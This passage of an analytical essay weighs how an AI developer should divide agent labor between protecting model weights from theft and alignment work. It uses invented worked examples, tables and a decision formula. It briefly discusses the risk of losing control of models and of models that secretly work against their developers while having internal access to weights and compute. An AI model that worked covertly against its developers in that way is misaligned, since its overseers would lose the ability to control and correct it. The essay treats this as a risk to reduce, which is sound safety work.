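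Ladish guesses that top-level security would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Spending that much would put a company at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't, so he doubts that companies will reach that level on their own. Aschenbrenner agrees that individual companies lack the incentive, but argues that the country as a whole would gain from better security. He thinks it is better to progress at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to progress at full speed and have everything stolen.

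This comparison favors security too much, because theft isn't certain without security and is still possible with it. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and makes 12 months of progress a year, while its rival makes eight. After a year, its lead will be 16 months. If security slows the developer's progress by 10%, the lead will be 14.8 months. Now suppose that a theft would wipe out the lead and that security reduces the chance of theft from 30% to 20%.

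| | Lead after a year without theft | Chance of no theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra security | 16 months | 70% | 11.2 months |
| With it | 14.8 months | 80% | 11.8 months |

The average lead is still longer with security, but only slightly. If security reduced the chance of theft only to 25%, the average lead would be 11.1 months, slightly shorter than if the developer did nothing. A developer should therefore look for measures that greatly reduce the chance of theft for each week they take from research.

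AI labor can make some of these measures cheaper. If half of Ladish's third of the budget pays for skilled work, and agents do that work at a tenth of the cost, security falls from 33% of the budget to about 18%. These proportions are invented. Even 18% would be a serious handicap in a competitive market. A national rule that applied to every developer would remove the handicap against domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own security experts, and a company can't replace either with agents.

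### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner compares the situation to the start of nuclear physics. In the late 1930s, Leo Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing results that could help Nazi Germany build a bomb. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. American physicists eventually kept their work secret, and Aschenbrenner thinks they did so just in time. But secrecy had limits, since Soviet spies still got detailed information about the bomb.

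Secrecy also creates political risks. Aschenbrenner thinks perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. If a company restricts knowledge that strictly, fewer spies can learn about the breakthrough, but fewer employees can notice that someone is planning to misuse it. Strong security can make the authorized misuse that worries Shlegeris and jbash easier to hide. It may also leave one or two companies, or the government that protects them, in control of the most powerful models.

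Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which research ideas companies should share. They say it is highly contested whether sharing general improvements in AI widely does more good than harm. The highest levels of protection for ideas could restrict researchers' travel and conversations, which would make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes.

Most of these objections apply to secret ideas more than to protected weights. A company can keep its weights in an isolated building and still publish its safety research, report dangerous capabilities and let outside reviewers examine the model on its premises. Weight theft is also a poor remedy for concentrated power, because it gives the model to the most capable attackers. If a society wants more people to have a model, the developer can release it after a public debate about the risks. The objections are a good reason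 to prefer security measures that outsiders can inspect, and to spend some AI labor preparing records for those outsiders.

### A worked allocation

Suppose a developer allocates its AI labor in blocks of 5%. It considers only two disasters, having its models stolen and losing control of them, and regards the two as equally bad. With no AI labor on security, the chance of theft is 30%. Each block spent on alignment lowers the chance of losing control by one percentage point.

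| AI labor on security | Chance of theft | Points removed by this block | Points the block would remove in alignment | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 30% to 20% | 10 | 1 | Security |
| Second 5% | 20% to 18% | 2 | 1 | Security |
| Third 5% | 18% to 17.5% | 0.5 | 1 | Alignment |

Security should get 10% of the labor. At that share, the chance of theft is still 18%, which may be far more than the company finds acceptable. Theft may even still be the first risk to constrain the company. Adding more agents would reduce the chance of theft very little, so the company should try to reduce it by other means, such as new buildings, stricter rules or fewer customers with access.

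The numbers are invented, but returns probably fall this way. The first agents can install missing updates and delete forgotten copies of the weights. Agents added later increasingly wait for employees to check their work, managers to make decisions, or suppliers to deliver.

The arguments for and against priority change the values in the example. The table below gives the value of each block of security labor in points of the risk of losing control, so a block is worth spending on security if its value is above 1.

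| Change to the example | Value of the second 5% | Value of the third 5% | Security's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Distillation and open models make theft only 40% as harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Theft is three times as harmful as losing control | 6 | 1.5 | At least 15% |
| Each block also removes 0.6 points of the risk of losing control | 2.6 | 1.1 | At least 15% |

The last change is quite plausible. Shlegeris thinks most of the early risk from models that secretly work against their developers comes from using them inside the company for AI research, where they have access to weights and computing power. Limiting that access also makes theft harder. A developer that budgets for security and alignment separately may undervalue work that serves both.

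The constant return on alignment work is the least realistic assumption. With 90% of the labor, alignment gets 18 blocks, and the eighteenth may well remove less than one point. If it removes only 0.4 points, the developer should move that block to security. The developer has to compare the value of the last block on each side rather than the average value of the two fields.

Real developers also spend much of their AI labor on serving customers and making models more capable. If a company gives 10% of its AI labor to security, 10% to alignment and 80% to everything else, it can take more labor for security from the 80% instead of from alignment. Carlsmith worries that developers will invest too little in safety work overall, and arguments about how to divide a small safety budget can distract from how large that budget should be.

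### If theft also cuts alignment work short

In the example so far, the two disasters are unrelated, but Aschenbrenner's main argument is that theft takes away time for alignment. We can include this by assuming the worst case, in which a theft makes all alignment work useless.

Let *P* be the chance of theft as a fraction, *B* the number of points that alignment work removes if no theft happens, and *d* the number of points of theft risk that the next block of security labor removes. Two things change:

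- A block of alignment labor helps only if no theft happens, so on average it removes 1 − *P* points instead of one.
- Each point of theft risk that security removes also protects a hundredth of alignment's benefit, so the block of security labor is worth *d*(1 + *B*/100) points instead of *d*.

Security should get the next block if

d > (1 − P) / (1 + B/100).

With 10% of the labor on security, *P* is 0.18. The other 18 blocks remove one point each, so *B* is 18. The third security block now has to remove only about 0.7 points, instead of one, to be worthwhile. It removes 0.5, so security's share stays at 10%.

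The share would rise to 15% if much more depended on alignment work, including the work people do.

| Points that alignment work removes if no theft happens | What the third security block must remove | Security's share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.7 points | 10% |
| 40 | 0.59 points | 10% |
| 80 | 0.46 points | At least 15% |

To give security more than 10% of its AI labor, a developer would have to believe that alignment work can reduce the probability of losing control of its models by at least about 64 percentage points, say from 80% to 16%, and that a theft would undo all of that reduction. Some researchers do put the probability without alignment work that high, but the assumption that a theft would undo all the progress is probably too strong. Alignment methods that the developer has already published would survive a theft, and even a reckless thief has some interest in keeping control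 of the model.

The connection matters more when a decision is close. If the second block lowered the chance of theft only from 20% to 19.2%, then in the simple example it would be worth 0.8 points in security and one point in alignment, so it would go to alignment. Once the developer counts the alignment work that security protects, the block is worth about 0.95 points in security and 0.8 in alignment, so security's share rises from 5% to 10%.

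### From an example to a budget

Published figures are only a loose guide because they measure different things. Ladish's figure of one third is a share of money, much of which would go to buildings, hardware and staff. Shlegeris has described a reasonable effort by a developer as spending perhaps 10% of its budget on preventing catastrophes of all kinds. Carlsmith deliberately takes no position on how much computing power safety work needs.

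A developer can get better numbers from its own tests. It could run a set of trial thefts, give security an extra 5% of its agents for a month, then repeat the thefts and see how many more fail. Alignment has no equally simple test, which biases decisions toward security. A manager who sees the success rate of trial thefts fall from 20% to 18% may prefer that to a research result whose value nobody can measure, even if the research is worth more. The developer will have to rely partly on expert judgment to estimate the value of extra alignment work, and it should admit how uncertain that estimate is.

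Security's share of AI labor also doesn't have to stay the same all year. Giving security 20% for four months and 5% for the next eight uses as much labor as giving it 10% throughout, if the total stays constant. Early work protects every model the company trains afterwards, so tasks that other work depends on, such as writing specifications for chip makers, belong in the first four months. If agents will be twice as productive by the summer, a large code rewrite that nothing else depends on can wait and will then take half as much labor. But the company should fix flaws that already expose the weights right away, because a thief who uses one keeps the copy for good.
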